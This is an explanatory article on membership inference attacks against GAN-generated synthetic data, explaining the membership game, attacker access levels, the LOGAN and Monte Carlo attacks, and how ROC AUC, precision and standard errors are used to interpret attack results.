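# Membership inference attacks on GAN-generated synthetic data and how ROC AUC measures them

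## GANs, membership attacks and the ROC AUC score

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that learns from real records, such as photographs, hospital tables, genomes or location histories, and produces artificial records that resemble them. An organisation that is not allowed to share its real records can train a GAN on them and share the artificial ones, known as synthetic data, instead. In a membership inference attack, an outsider takes one person's record and tries to work out from the synthetic data whether the GAN was trained on it. Researchers use these attacks to test whether synthetic data protects the people in the real records. They usually report an attack's success as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC, or AUC). Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

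Learning that a record was in a training set can reveal sensitive information about its owner. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, a survey by Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), gives the usual example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with a certain disease. Anyone who recognises a record as part of that training set also learns that its owner very probably has the disease. The survey also cites a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that counts such a finding as a confidentiality violation.

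### How a GAN learns

The design comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who trained two neural networks against each other. The generator, G, takes a string of random numbers z (the "noise" or "latent code") and turns it into a record G(z). The discriminator, D, takes a record x and returns D(x), a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that x came from the training data and not from the generator. They compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In symbols, the contest is

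$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term averages over real records and is high when the discriminator gives them values near 1. The second averages over generated records and is high when the discriminator gives them values near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the sum and the generator's weights to lower it. Since G appears only in the second term, the generator can lower the sum only by producing records that the discriminator classifies as real.

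Training alternates between the two networks. The developer draws a batch of noise and a batch of training records and adjusts the discriminator a little, then, after one or more such steps, draws fresh noise and adjusts the generator a little. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step per generator step, because training the discriminator to completion each time would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, make it overfit. They also changed the generator's objective in practice. Early on, the generated records are so poor that the discriminator confidently rejects them, and the second term then has almost no gradient for training the generator. Having the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead leads to the same end point but provides a stronger gradient at the start.

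For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data is the density of real records at x and p_g is the density of generated ones. If the generator matches the real distribution exactly, this ratio is 1/2 everywhere, and the discriminator can do no better than guess at random. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and uses the true distribution of the data. In practice, the discriminator sees only the training records, and the objective does not penalise copying them, so a generator that reproduced those records would fool it at least as well as one that had learned the population distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the nearest training image next to some of their generated images to show that the network had not memorised its data. Many later privacy attacks start from the same comparison but use a computed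 distance instead of visual inspection.

A GAN also has no formula for p_g. Anyone with the generator can draw as many records as they like, but they can't compute a given record's probability directly. An attacker who wants to know whether the generator is especially likely to produce a certain person's record has to estimate that from samples.

Data holders also have reason to release the samples. Olagoke, Vadhan and Neel (2023), in *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks*, describe the usual motive. The law or a contract restricts the sharing of private data, so the holder trains a generative model on it and shares either the generator or a synthetic dataset for others to analyse. GANs were the dominant method for generating images, audio, video and tables from 2014 until diffusion models, another family of generators, arrived. Olagoke and colleagues cite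 a finding that diffusion models memorised up to five times as much of their training data as GANs did, which would make GANs the more natural choice for sensitive records. Their paper examines whether GANs deserve this reputation for better privacy.

### The membership game

To measure leakage, researchers turn the attack into a game with a referee, a device they took over from cryptography. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, collected the versions in use and rewrote them in a common notation. Applied to a GAN, the game goes like this:

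1. The referee draws a training set at random from a population and trains a GAN on it. This is the target GAN.
2. The referee flips a fair coin. On heads, the referee picks a record from the training set, a member. On tails, the referee draws a fresh record from the same population, a non-member.
3. The referee hands this candidate record to the attacker, along with whatever access the scenario allows, for instance a batch of generated samples.
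4. The attacker answers with a score. A higher score means that the attacker thinks membership more likely.

In Salem and colleagues' version, the attacker simply guesses yes or no. In others, including *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), the attacker returns a score, and a threshold converts it into a yes or no. Attacks on GANs nearly always produce such a score, which makes it possible to draw an ROC curve.

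Members and non-members must come from the same population. Olagoke and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees only the candidate record then cannot do better than guessing, because members' and non-members' records have the same distribution. Any success beyond guessing must therefore come from the generated samples. This conclusion does not hold if the populations differ. For example, if the members were patients of one hospital and the non-members patients of another, an attack could score well by recognising the hospital, even if the GAN leaked nothing about individuals.

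Versions of the membership game also differ in smaller details that can matter. In Salem and colleagues' running example, the fresh record drawn when the coin lands tails may happen to be in the training set, whereas Carlini and colleagues rule this out. This makes no difference with high-resolution images, but it does with a short table in which many people share the same row. Salem and colleagues found that the differences between some variants of the game could change what a result means and shift the numbers substantially.

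The kind of risk the game measures depends on how the candidates are chosen. If they are chosen at random, as in the steps above, the game measures the average risk across the population. If the candidate is fixed in advance, it measures the risk to that person. If the attacker may choose the candidate, it measures the worst case, and a sensible attacker will choose an outlier, someone whose record is unlike the rest. Salem and colleagues warn that the risk to outliers can be far higher than the average.

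Retraining a GAN for every coin flip is impractical. In practice, experimenters train one target GAN, whose training records are the members, and set aside other records from the same source as non-members. They then use the attack to score a few hundred or a few thousand records from each group.

### What the attacker can reach

Step 3 of the game leaves the attacker's access open. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *GAN-Leaks*, sorted the possibilities into four levels.

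| Level | What the attacker has | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Full black-box | Generated samples only | A published synthetic dataset |
| Partial black-box | Samples, plus control of the noise that produces each one | An image-editing service whose users steer the output |
| White-box generator | The generator's weights | Researchers publish a trained generator with its code |
| Accessible discriminator | The weights of both networks | A developer publishes the whole model so that others can train it further |

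Each level includes the powers of the one above it in the table. The discriminator is the most useful network to an attacker because it is the only one that handled the training records directly. It was trained to give them high values, and if it has overfitted, it gives members higher values than comparable non-members. But drawing samples takes only the generator, and developers normally discard the discriminator once training ends, as Chen and colleagues note. A hospital or statistical office that releases a synthetic table publishes neither network. The recipients get the rows and columns without the noise vectors that produced them, and they can't request a particular kind of record. The full black-box attack is therefore the realistic one for a data release, and it is also the hardest. An attacker targeting a classifier can get a confidence value for the candidate record, but an attacker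 with only a synthetic table has to build a score from its rows.

The four levels describe only the attacker's access to the target GAN, not what else the attacker knows. Olagoke and colleagues call their setting black-box, yet their attacker also holds fresh records from the population that the target GAN never saw. Such reference data can make a large difference because the attacker can use them to estimate how common records like the candidate's are in the population. Two attacks that both use "only samples" from the GAN may differ in whether they also use reference data, so it helps to check this before comparing their results.

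### Copying, overfitting and a membership signal

A GAN can stay tied to its training records in more than one way, and the words for this are easy to confuse.

The crudest way a GAN can leak its training data is to output a training record or a nearly identical one. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020) calls both "data-copying". Its test needs three sets of records: the training set, a generated set, and a held-out set from the same population. If the generated records lie closer to the training records than the held-out ones do, the generator is copying. The test needs the held-out set because closeness alone is weak evidence of copying. In a table with only age, sex and region, a synthetic row will match some real person by accident. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) defines copying for individual records. A generator copies a training record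 if its output is much more concentrated near that record than the population is. Two user-chosen parameters set how strict this definition is.

Overfitting is the broader fault of fitting the training records better than fresh records from the same source. In a classifier it appears as a gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on test data. According to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, but it is not necessary. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) compared classifiers trained on the commercial services of Google and Amazon, and the Google model leaked more than an Amazon model that was more overfitted. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on shopping records with and without label smoothing, a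 technique that softens the labels during training. Smoothing raised both accuracy on unseen data, from 87.5% to 88.5%, and the attack's AUC, from 0.573 to 0.594. The members that remained exposed in models without much overfitting were often outliers within their class. These results come from classifiers, which answer queries about a given record, so they apply to GANs only as a warning that good quality on fresh data does not prove privacy.

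A membership signal is any difference, however slight, between the scores that members and non-members tend to get. Copying training records produces a signal, but so can subtler effects. For example, if a generator puts slightly more samples in a wide neighbourhood around each training record than it otherwise would, members will score a little higher on average over thousands of candidates, even though no synthetic row looks like any real person's record. The AUC measures only this signal, so a value above 0.5 is not evidence that the release contains anyone's record. A value near 0.5 does not rule out copying either. If a GAN copied one member in a hundred and its output revealed nothing about the rest, the AUC would be 0.505.

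Three related terms appear in the same literature. In attribute inference, an attacker tries to infer an unknown value in a person's record, such as a diagnosis, from the released data and the values already known. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of one group in it. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit, set by a budget called epsilon, on how much one record can change the probabilities of what is released.

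### From scores to a curve

Take an attacker who holds a synthetic dataset and eight candidate records, four members and four non-members. For each candidate the attacker finds the nearest synthetic record and notes the distance. An overfitted generator tends to place samples close to its training records, so a small distance counts as evidence of membership. The distances are:

- members: 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9
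- non-members: 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8

The attacker must now decide how small is small enough. Any choice of threshold gives two error figures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags as members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. With the threshold at 0.5, the attack flags three of the four members and one of the four non-members, so the TPR is 0.75 and the FPR 0.25. Raising the threshold step by step gives the whole range:

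| Flag if distance is at most | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing flagged) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots these points, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. It starts in the lower left corner, where the attack flags nobody, and rises to 0.25 when the attack flags the member at 0.2. The false alarm at 0.3 moves the curve right by 0.25. The members at 0.4 and 0.5 then raise it to 0.75 in two steps. Three more false alarms move it to the right-hand edge, and the last member, at 0.9, raises it to the upper right corner. The curve for an attack that guessed at random would follow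 the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right, apart from random variation. The curve for a perfect attack would go straight up the left side and then along the top.

The AUC is the area under this curve. Here the area consists of four columns, each 0.25 wide. The first is 0.25 high and the other three are 0.75 high, so the AUC is 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75) = 0.625.

There is a second way to arrive at the same number, and it gives the AUC its meaning. As Dowding and Haufe (2018), in *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics*, set out, the area equals the probability that the attack correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair, one from each group. Four members and four non-members make 16 pairs. The member at 0.2 is closer than all four non-members, which is four pairs right. The members at 0.4 and 0.5 are each closer than three non-members,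 which adds six. The member at 0.9 is farther away than every non-member and adds none. Ten pairs out of 16 is 0.625. (A tie would count as half.)

Members like the one at 0.9 also appear in real experiments. GANs tend to miss parts of their training data, so some members have no synthetic record near them, and a distance attack ranks them below people who weren't in the training data. With enough such members, the AUC can fall below 0.5. An attacker could exploit this by reversing the ranking, but only if they knew to do so before seeing the true membership labels.

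### Why these attacks are scored by AUC

The distance to the nearest synthetic record has no natural cut-off. A value of 0.5 may be close in one dataset and far in another, depending on the number of columns and their units. The distance also depends on how many samples the attacker has, because extra samples can shorten it but never lengthen it. A real attacker would still have to choose a threshold. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a procedure for attacks on classifiers: the attacker trains their own model on similar data, where membership is known, and picks the threshold that catches the most members while keeping the FPR under a chosen limit. Researchers can compute the AUC without choosing a threshold, because it covers all of them. It measures how well the attack ranks members above non-members, but not whether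 an attacker would have known which threshold to use.

Researchers can also use the AUC to compare attacks that score on different scales. One attack may return a distance, another a count of nearby samples, and another the output of a neural network. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every distance or taking its logarithm does not change it.

Finally, the AUC does not depend on how many of the candidates are members. The TPR is a share of the members alone and the FPR a share of the non-members alone, so adding more of either group leaves both where they were, apart from sampling noise. Accuracy lacks this property. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, an attack that answers "non-member" every time is right 99% of the time and has found nobody. Carlini and colleagues prefer the pair of TPR and FPR for the same reason, since the share of members in the population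 is often unknown. (They also argue that the area under the curve is the wrong summary of that pair, because much of it comes from false positive rates that no attacker could tolerate.)

For the person whose record the attack flags, though, the share of members matters a great deal. The chance that a flagged record really is a member is the attack's precision, and Jayaraman and colleagues write it as

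$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + \gamma \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where γ is the number of non-members for every member among the candidates. Take the small example again with its threshold at 0.5, so that the TPR is 0.75 and the FPR 0.25. With equal numbers of members and non-members, precision is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25), or 75%. With nine non-members to every member it is 0.75 / (0.75 + 2.25), or 25%. With 99 to one it drops to about 3%, and nearly every accusation is false. The AUC is 0.625 in all three cases.

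Even a very strong attack has low precision when non-members far outnumber members. Jayaraman and colleagues work out a case with an FPR of 1%, a TPR that may reach 99%, and a hundred non-members per member, in which a flagged record is about as likely to be a non-member as a member. They think such imbalance is normal, and give the example of an epidemic in which the training set holds the patients admitted to a hospital and the non-members are everyone else in the city.

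In other cases, the attacker starts with near-even odds. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker who knows that a certain person took part in one of two medical studies and wants to know which. A modest AUC would be more useful to that attacker. The starting odds depend on what the attacker already knew and can't be determined from the GAN. The AUC measures how well an attack ranks people, so to interpret it, the reader must also estimate how many of them could be members.

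The AUC also depends as much on the attack as on the GAN. Khalil and colleagues describe an AUC of 50% as perfect privacy, which is too generous. It shows that one attack, with one kind of access, did no better than chance at ranking members above non-members. A better attack on the same synthetic data may score higher, so a measured AUC is only a lower bound on the leakage.

### Two tools for reading an AUC

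Experiments on GANs often report values such as 0.52 or 0.54, and it takes some arithmetic to know whether they mean anything. If an attack has no ability at all, its measured AUC will still stray from 0.5, because the experimenter tests it on a limited number of records. Dowding and Haufe give the variance in that case. For n members and m non-members, the standard error, which is its square root, is

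$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n + m + 1}{12\,n\,m}}$$

With 500 members and 500 non-members, the standard error of the AUC at chance level is about 0.018. An attack that does no better than guessing will score between 0.464 and 0.536 about 95% of the time, so a single result of 0.53 is consistent with chance. A result of 0.56 is more than three standard errors above chance and unlikely to be luck. With 100 of each, the standard error is 0.041. With 5,000 of each, it is below 0.006, and 0.53 is clearly distinguishable from chance, though the attack is still weak. The smaller group limits precision, so an experiment with 50 members and 5,000 non-members is no more precise than one with 100 of each.

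For the eight candidates in the worked example, the formula gives 0.22, so an AUC of 0.625 could easily arise by chance. Four members and four non-members can fall in 70 different orders, and 24 of those rank ten or more pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of at least 0.625.

The formula assumes that the records are independent. Several visits by the same patient, or several members of one family, provide less information than the same number of unrelated records, so the true error is larger. The formula also ignores variation between training runs, although a second GAN trained on the same records from a different random start will give a somewhat different AUC. And it applies only to one attack chosen in advance. A researcher who tries twenty unrelated attacks that are no better than chance, with 500 records in each group, should expect the best AUC to be about 0.53. When the AUC is well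 away from 0.5, the formula needs extra terms, which Dowding and Haufe also supply, but the standard error changes little. At an AUC of 0.7 with 500 records in each group, it is about 0.016.

The other tool links the AUC to a single point on the curve. Some papers report an AUC, others the TPR at some chosen FPR, and a reader may want to know whether the figures are compatible. An ROC curve never goes down as it moves to the right. If it has reached a height t at false positive rate a, it stays at t or above over the remaining width, 1 − a. The area under it must therefore be at least that of the rectangle:

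$$\text{AUC} \geq (1 - a) \times \text{TPR at FPR } a$$

In the worked example, the TPR is 0.75 at an FPR of 0.25, so the AUC must be at least 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The actual AUC is 0.625. Suppose a paper reports that an attack finds 70% of members at an FPR of 10%. The AUC must then be at least 0.63. If the paper gives an AUC of 0.55 for the same attack, the two figures cannot come from the same curve. They may come from different test sets or training runs, or one of them may be a mistake. Averaging over repeated runs does not explain the conflict if both averages cover the same runs, because the inequality holds in each run and therefore for the averages.

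The bound is deliberately loose because it allows the attack to be useless or worse everywhere else on the curve. A tighter bound, 0.5 + (t − a)/2, holds if the curve never drops below the straight lines joining its points to the two corners. In the worked example, the AUC would then have to be at least 0.75, but the actual AUC is lower because the member at 0.9 comes last, which keeps the curve lower across the whole FPR range. Published curves for GANs can also drop below these lines, so the rectangle is the safer check. It also shows that an AUC near one half doesn't rule out a strong attack at a low FPR. An AUC of 0.52 is compatible, in theory, with an attack that finds half of all members at an FPR of 1%.

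## The first attacks: copying the GAN and counting near neighbours

In *LOGAN*, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) carried out the first membership inference attacks on generative models. Since a generator returns no confidence values, they trained a second GAN and used its discriminator to score the candidates. Their paper appeared in a privacy journal in 2019. That year, another group scored candidates by counting the generated samples close to each one. Both attacks can run on generated samples alone. Neither paper reports an AUC, so readers need to convert the results before comparing them with later ones.

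### Training a second GAN on the target's samples

The full black-box version of LOGAN has four steps:

1. The attacker collects samples from the target GAN.
2. The attacker trains a new GAN on those samples, as if they were real records. The new discriminator learns to give high values to the target's samples and low values to the output of the new generator.
3. The attacker runs every candidate record through the new discriminator and sorts the candidates by the value it returns.
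4. The attacker names the top n candidates as members, where n is the size of the training set. Hayes and colleagues assume that the attacker knows this number.

The new discriminator never handles a real record before step 3, so it may seem odd that it can tell members from non-members. Hayes and colleagues reasoned that a network trained to find statistical differences between two sources would pick up overfitting that a person could not see. The formula for the best possible discriminator makes this more precise. In the attacker's GAN, the target's samples take the place of the real data, so the best discriminator returns

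$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{target}}(x) + p_{\text{copy}}(x)}$$

where p_target is the density of the target GAN's samples at x and p_copy is the density of the samples from the attacker's generator. The score is high wherever the target GAN produces more samples than the copy does. If the copy has learned only the broad pattern of the data, it will not reproduce the extra samples that an overfitted target places around its training records, and members will tend to score higher. A perfect copy would ruin the attack, because the formula would then return one half for every candidate.

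The attacker does not need to know the target's architecture or how its developer trained it, and the target does not have to be a GAN. The attack takes little compute. Hayes and colleagues needed about 50,000 training steps with 32 samples each, which took some 42 minutes on one graphics card. An attacker who can query the generator at will can get the roughly 1.6 million samples this requires, but one who has only a published table of a few thousand rows would have to train on the same rows repeatedly.

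### Faces, objects and retinas

Hayes and colleagues tested the attack on three image collections: 13,233 photographs of faces from the web (Labeled Faces in the Wild), the 60,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and 88,702 medical images of retinas. For the faces and CIFAR-10, they trained each target on a random tenth of the images and used the rest as non-members. For the faces, they also trained on just the photographs of the ten people who appear most often, which make up 12.2% of that collection.

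The attacks targeted three kinds of model. DCGAN is a GAN built from convolutional layers, a standard design for images. DCGAN+VAE combines it with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and reconstruct records. BEGAN's discriminator tries to reconstruct images, and the model's training depends on how well it reconstructs real and generated ones. The attacker's own GAN was always a DCGAN.

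For comparison, Hayes and colleagues also ran steps 3 and 4 with the target's own discriminator. The table shows the share of true members among the n candidates that each attack classified as members.

| Training set | Target | Guessing | Target's own discriminator | Samples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most photographed people | DCGAN | 12% | 98% | 63% |
| Ten most photographed people | DCGAN+VAE | 12% | 97% | 63% |
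| Random tenth of the faces | DCGAN | 10% | 100% | 40% |
| Random tenth of the faces | DCGAN+VAE | 10% | 100% | 38% |
| Random tenth of CIFAR-10 | DCGAN | 10% | 100% | 37% |
| Random tenth of CIFAR-10 | DCGAN+VAE | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Retinas with disease | DCGAN | 20% | 95% | 22% |

After long training, the target's own discriminator identified nearly the whole training set in most cases. On the ten most photographed people, it identified 80% after 100 passes through the data and 98% after 400. On CIFAR-10, the discriminator of the DCGAN+VAE revealed little about membership until about 250 passes, after which the share identified rose to 80%. BEGAN leaked much less, with 60% and 62% on the two selections of faces and 19% on CIFAR-10, so Hayes and colleagues left it out of the samples-only tests.

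A discriminator can therefore memorise its training set almost completely while the generator's samples reveal far less. For DCGAN on CIFAR-10, the attack on the discriminator reached 100% accuracy. The attack that used only generated samples reached 37%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing.

The highest samples-only result, 63%, is for the ten most photographed people. Members and non-members come from different populations in that test, so an attack could do well simply by recognising the ten faces. The 40% for the random tenth is the more trustworthy figure for faces because it avoids this problem.

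The retina experiment has the same flaw. Each image is graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The training set was the images graded 2 to 4, so the non-members were eyes with little or no disease. Even with this unintended help, the samples-only attack identified only 22% correctly, against 20% for guessing. When Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker 30% of the training images and 30% of the others, with their membership labels, the result rose to 81%. A discriminator trained with those labels could have learned to recognise the disease, and the experiment can't distinguish that from leakage about individual patients.

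The same extra knowledge also helped on the random tenths, where no such confusion arises, raising the result from 40% to 60% on faces and from 37% to 58% on CIFAR-10. Other additions did not help. An attacker who trained a shadow model on a known tenth of the training faces and mixed its samples with the target's got only about 18%. A classifier trained to separate the target's samples from known non-members did no better than guessing, although Olagoke and colleagues later had more success with detectors trained to make a similar distinction.

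Hayes and colleagues also tested defences against the attack that uses the target's own discriminator. Dropout, which switches off random connections during training, reduced the attack's lead over guessing from 89 to 70 percentage points on the ten most photographed people, but it slowed training considerably. With a form of differential privacy, the attack did no better than guessing at an epsilon of 1.5, but it reached 85% again at 28.3. The images were very poor at any epsilon below 10.

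### From the top n to a point on the ROC curve

Hayes and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean the share of true members among the n candidates that the attacker names, not the share of all candidates that the attack classifies correctly. Together with the numbers of members and non-members, this share determines one point on the ROC curve.

Take DCGAN on CIFAR-10. There are 6,000 members and 54,000 non-members. The attacker names 6,000 images, and 37% of them, or 2,220, are members. The other 3,780 are false alarms. So

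$$\text{TPR} = \frac{2{,}220}{6{,}000} = 0.37 \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{3{,}780}{54{,}000} = 0.07$$

In general, if a is the reported accuracy, n the number of members and m the number of non-members, then

$$\text{TPR} = a \qquad \text{FPR} = (1 - a)\,\frac{n}{m}$$

Because the attacker names exactly as many candidates as there are members, a is both the TPR and the precision of the attack. Accuracy in the ordinary sense would be 87.4% here, lower than the 90% an attacker would get by naming nobody.

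By the same formula, the attack on a random tenth of the faces has a TPR of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.07. For the DCGAN+VAE on CIFAR-10, the TPR is 0.20 and the FPR is 0.09. For the retinas, the TPR is 0.22 and the FPR is 0.19, which is very close to the diagonal of the ROC plot.

Olagoke and colleagues quote the CIFAR-10 result as a TPR of 0.37 at an FPR of 0.2, but that FPR can't be right for LOGAN's set-up. It would mean 10,800 false alarms, and the attacker names only 6,000 images in all. The correct FPR is about 0.07. (One passage in LOGAN gives the number of non-members as 50,000, although 60,000 minus 6,000 is 54,000. With 50,000, the FPR would be 0.076.) Olagoke and colleagues describe the attack as less than twice as good as the baseline, which is right for an FPR of 0.2, but at 0.07 the attack flags members more than five times as often as non-members.

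One point on the ROC curve is weak evidence about the AUC. The rectangle bound guarantees only 0.93 × 0.37, or 0.34, which is below the 0.5 of random guessing. The tighter bound gives 0.65, but LOGAN doesn't report the full curve, which is needed to check whether that bound applies. The attack may also do much worse elsewhere. Chen and colleagues reran it on GANs trained on a larger set of faces and measured AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57.

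LOGAN also found that the samples-only attack's lead over guessing shrank as the training set grew, until it was negligible when 90% of the candidates were members. Hayes and colleagues suspected that a small number of training records are inherently hard to capture. Part of the decline is arithmetic, though. When 90% of the candidates are members, guessing is right 90% of the time, so even a perfect attack can lead by only ten percentage points. Converting the results to TPR and FPR helps here too, because those rates do not shrink in this way.

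### Counting the samples near a candidate

Hayes and colleagues had also tried a much simpler attack. They averaged the Euclidean distance from each candidate to many generated samples and labelled the n candidates with the smallest averages as training members. On DCGANs trained on random 10% subsets of CIFAR-10 and of the faces, the attack did no better than guessing.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the attacker averages squared distances from a candidate x to samples g₁ to g_N, whose mean is ḡ. Then

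$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x - g_i \rVert^2 = \lVert x - \bar{g} \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert g_i - \bar{g} \rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on how far x lies from the average sample. A member with an unusual photograph ranks near the bottom even if the GAN produced a near-copy of it, because one close sample hardly changes an average over thousands. The identity does not hold exactly for the plain distances that Hayes and colleagues used, but distant samples dominate that average too.

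Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, avoided this problem by ignoring every sample beyond a certain distance. Their Monte Carlo attack draws N samples from the target and gives each candidate the score

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{\, i : d(x, g_i) \leq \varepsilon \,\}\bigr|$$

The score is the share of the target GAN's samples that fall within a radius ε of the candidate record. (This ε is unrelated to the epsilon of differential privacy.) If 30 out of a million samples fall inside the radius, the score is 0.00003. This estimates the probability that the target's next sample will fall there. Estimating a probability by counting random draws is usually called a "Monte Carlo" method. Members of an overfitted target's training set should score higher, but so will very ordinary records, whether or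 not they were in the training set, and the score does not correct for this.

The attacker must choose both the distance measure d and the radius. Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to tell whether they look alike, so Hilprecht and colleagues first reduced each image to a shorter description. One method, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which images vary most and keeps each image's position along the first 40. Another counts the edge directions in each part of the image. A third, for colour images, counts the pixels in each colour range. In each case, d is the Euclidean distance between the two images' descriptions.

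They tried two rules for setting the radius ε. The percentile rule sets ε at a low percentile, such as the lowest 0.1%, of the distances between every candidate and every sample. The median rule sets ε to the median of the distances from each candidate to its nearest sample. The median rule generally worked better and doesn't require choosing a percentile, but it needs a batch of candidates to compute the median. Olagoke and colleagues suggest that reference data could replace the batch.

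Under the median rule, half of the candidates have at least one sample within the radius and half have none. If the attacker names the top half as members, these are the candidates whose nearest samples are closest. The attacker would therefore make the same decisions using only the distance to the nearest sample, regardless of how many samples lie inside the radius. Hilprecht and colleagues also tested a version of the score that takes the distances inside the radius into account, and it gave identical results under the median rule.

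The experiments used DCGANs trained on a tenth of the training images from each of three collections (MNIST's handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST's small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10). The training sets were kept small to provoke overfitting. In each test, the attacker received 100 members and 100 non-members, drew a million samples from the target model, and labelled the 100 highest-scoring candidates as members. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack was right about 51% to 52% of the time against the GANs, and 60% of the time against VAEs trained on MNIST.

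These percentages are not directly comparable with LOGAN's. With equal groups, the formula for the FPR reduces to 1 − a, so 52% corresponds to a TPR of 0.52 and an FPR of 0.48, a gap of 0.04. LOGAN's 37% on CIFAR-10 is a smaller percentage but corresponds to a larger gap of 0.30. The FPR is high here because the attack names half of the candidates, and a stricter threshold would lower it.

The attacks' success also depends on the type of image. When Hilprecht and colleagues repeated LOGAN's attack on the digits, it did not do significantly better than guessing, even with the target's own discriminator. On CIFAR-10, it clearly beat the Monte Carlo attack. They attributed this to the poor quality of the generated CIFAR-10 images, because the Monte Carlo attack counts only very close samples and so needs the target to generate them.

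Researchers still use both attacks as baselines for tabular data. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran ten attacks on synthetic versions of 48 datasets from nine generators and ranked them by AUC in each run, with 1 as the best rank. Its version of LOGAN differs from the original because it trains the discriminator to separate the target's samples from reference data. The Monte Carlo attack had an average rank of 5.96 and LOGAN 6.40, against 3.60 for the leading attack, but each of the ten attacks came first in some runs. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on 57 datasets and found that the most successful attack had the highest AUC in only 16.2% of runs. A weak average rank is therefore not a good reason to leave an old attack out of a privacy test.

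### Testing a whole set of records

Hilprecht and colleagues also considered set membership inference. Here the attacker is a regulator who suspects that a company trained a model on data it had no right to use. The regulator holds many records from the suspect source and wants to know whether the company used them, but doesn't need an answer for each record.

In their test, the regulator receives two sets of 100 records, only one of which comes from the training set. The regulator scores all 200 records, takes the 100 with the highest scores, and picks the set that contributed more of them. Guessing is again right half the time. Against the GANs, the regulator picked the right set about 75% of the time for the digits, 70% for clothing and 65% for CIFAR-10. The same scores had given 51% to 52% for single records.

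These set results are about what we would expect if the records were independent. Suppose that, on average, 52 of the 100 top-scoring records come from the member set. That number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the member set contributes the majority in roughly 71% of tests. With an average of 51, the figure is about 61%.

The choices of distance and radius had a large effect. For the GAN trained on digits, replacing the principal components with edge directions lowered the set result from 75% to 64%. Keeping the principal components but setting the radius at the 1st percentile of all distances lowered it to between 47% and 52%, which is no better than guessing. A regulator who chose that radius would have missed a usable signal in the same samples.

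The regulator doesn't need to know the whole training set. In these experiments, 100 records out of several thousand were enough. The size of the training set also matters. When Hilprecht and colleagues trained VAEs on 40% of the digits instead of 10%, the set result fell from nearly 100% to 58%. They measured this only on VAEs but expected a similar effect on GANs.

An example with normally distributed scores shows how much an attacker gains by pooling records. If members' and non-members' scores have the same spread and members score slightly higher on average, an AUC of 0.52 for single records means that the two averages differ by only 0.071 standard deviations. Averaging the scores of 1,000 independent records from one group reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √1,000, or about 31.6. The difference between the groups stays the same, so it now equals 2.24 standard deviations of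 the average. An attacker comparing a set of 1,000 members with a set of 1,000 non-members will rank them correctly about 94% of the time.

For sets of k records, the general formula is

$$\text{AUC}_k = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, AUC₁ is the value for single records and AUC_k the value for sets.

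| Records in each set | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |

None of this makes the attack better at identifying any one record. The 1,000 scores still rank a member above a non-member only 52% of the time. But pooling could expose a person who contributed many records, such as years of hospital visits or location readings, if the attacker has those records.

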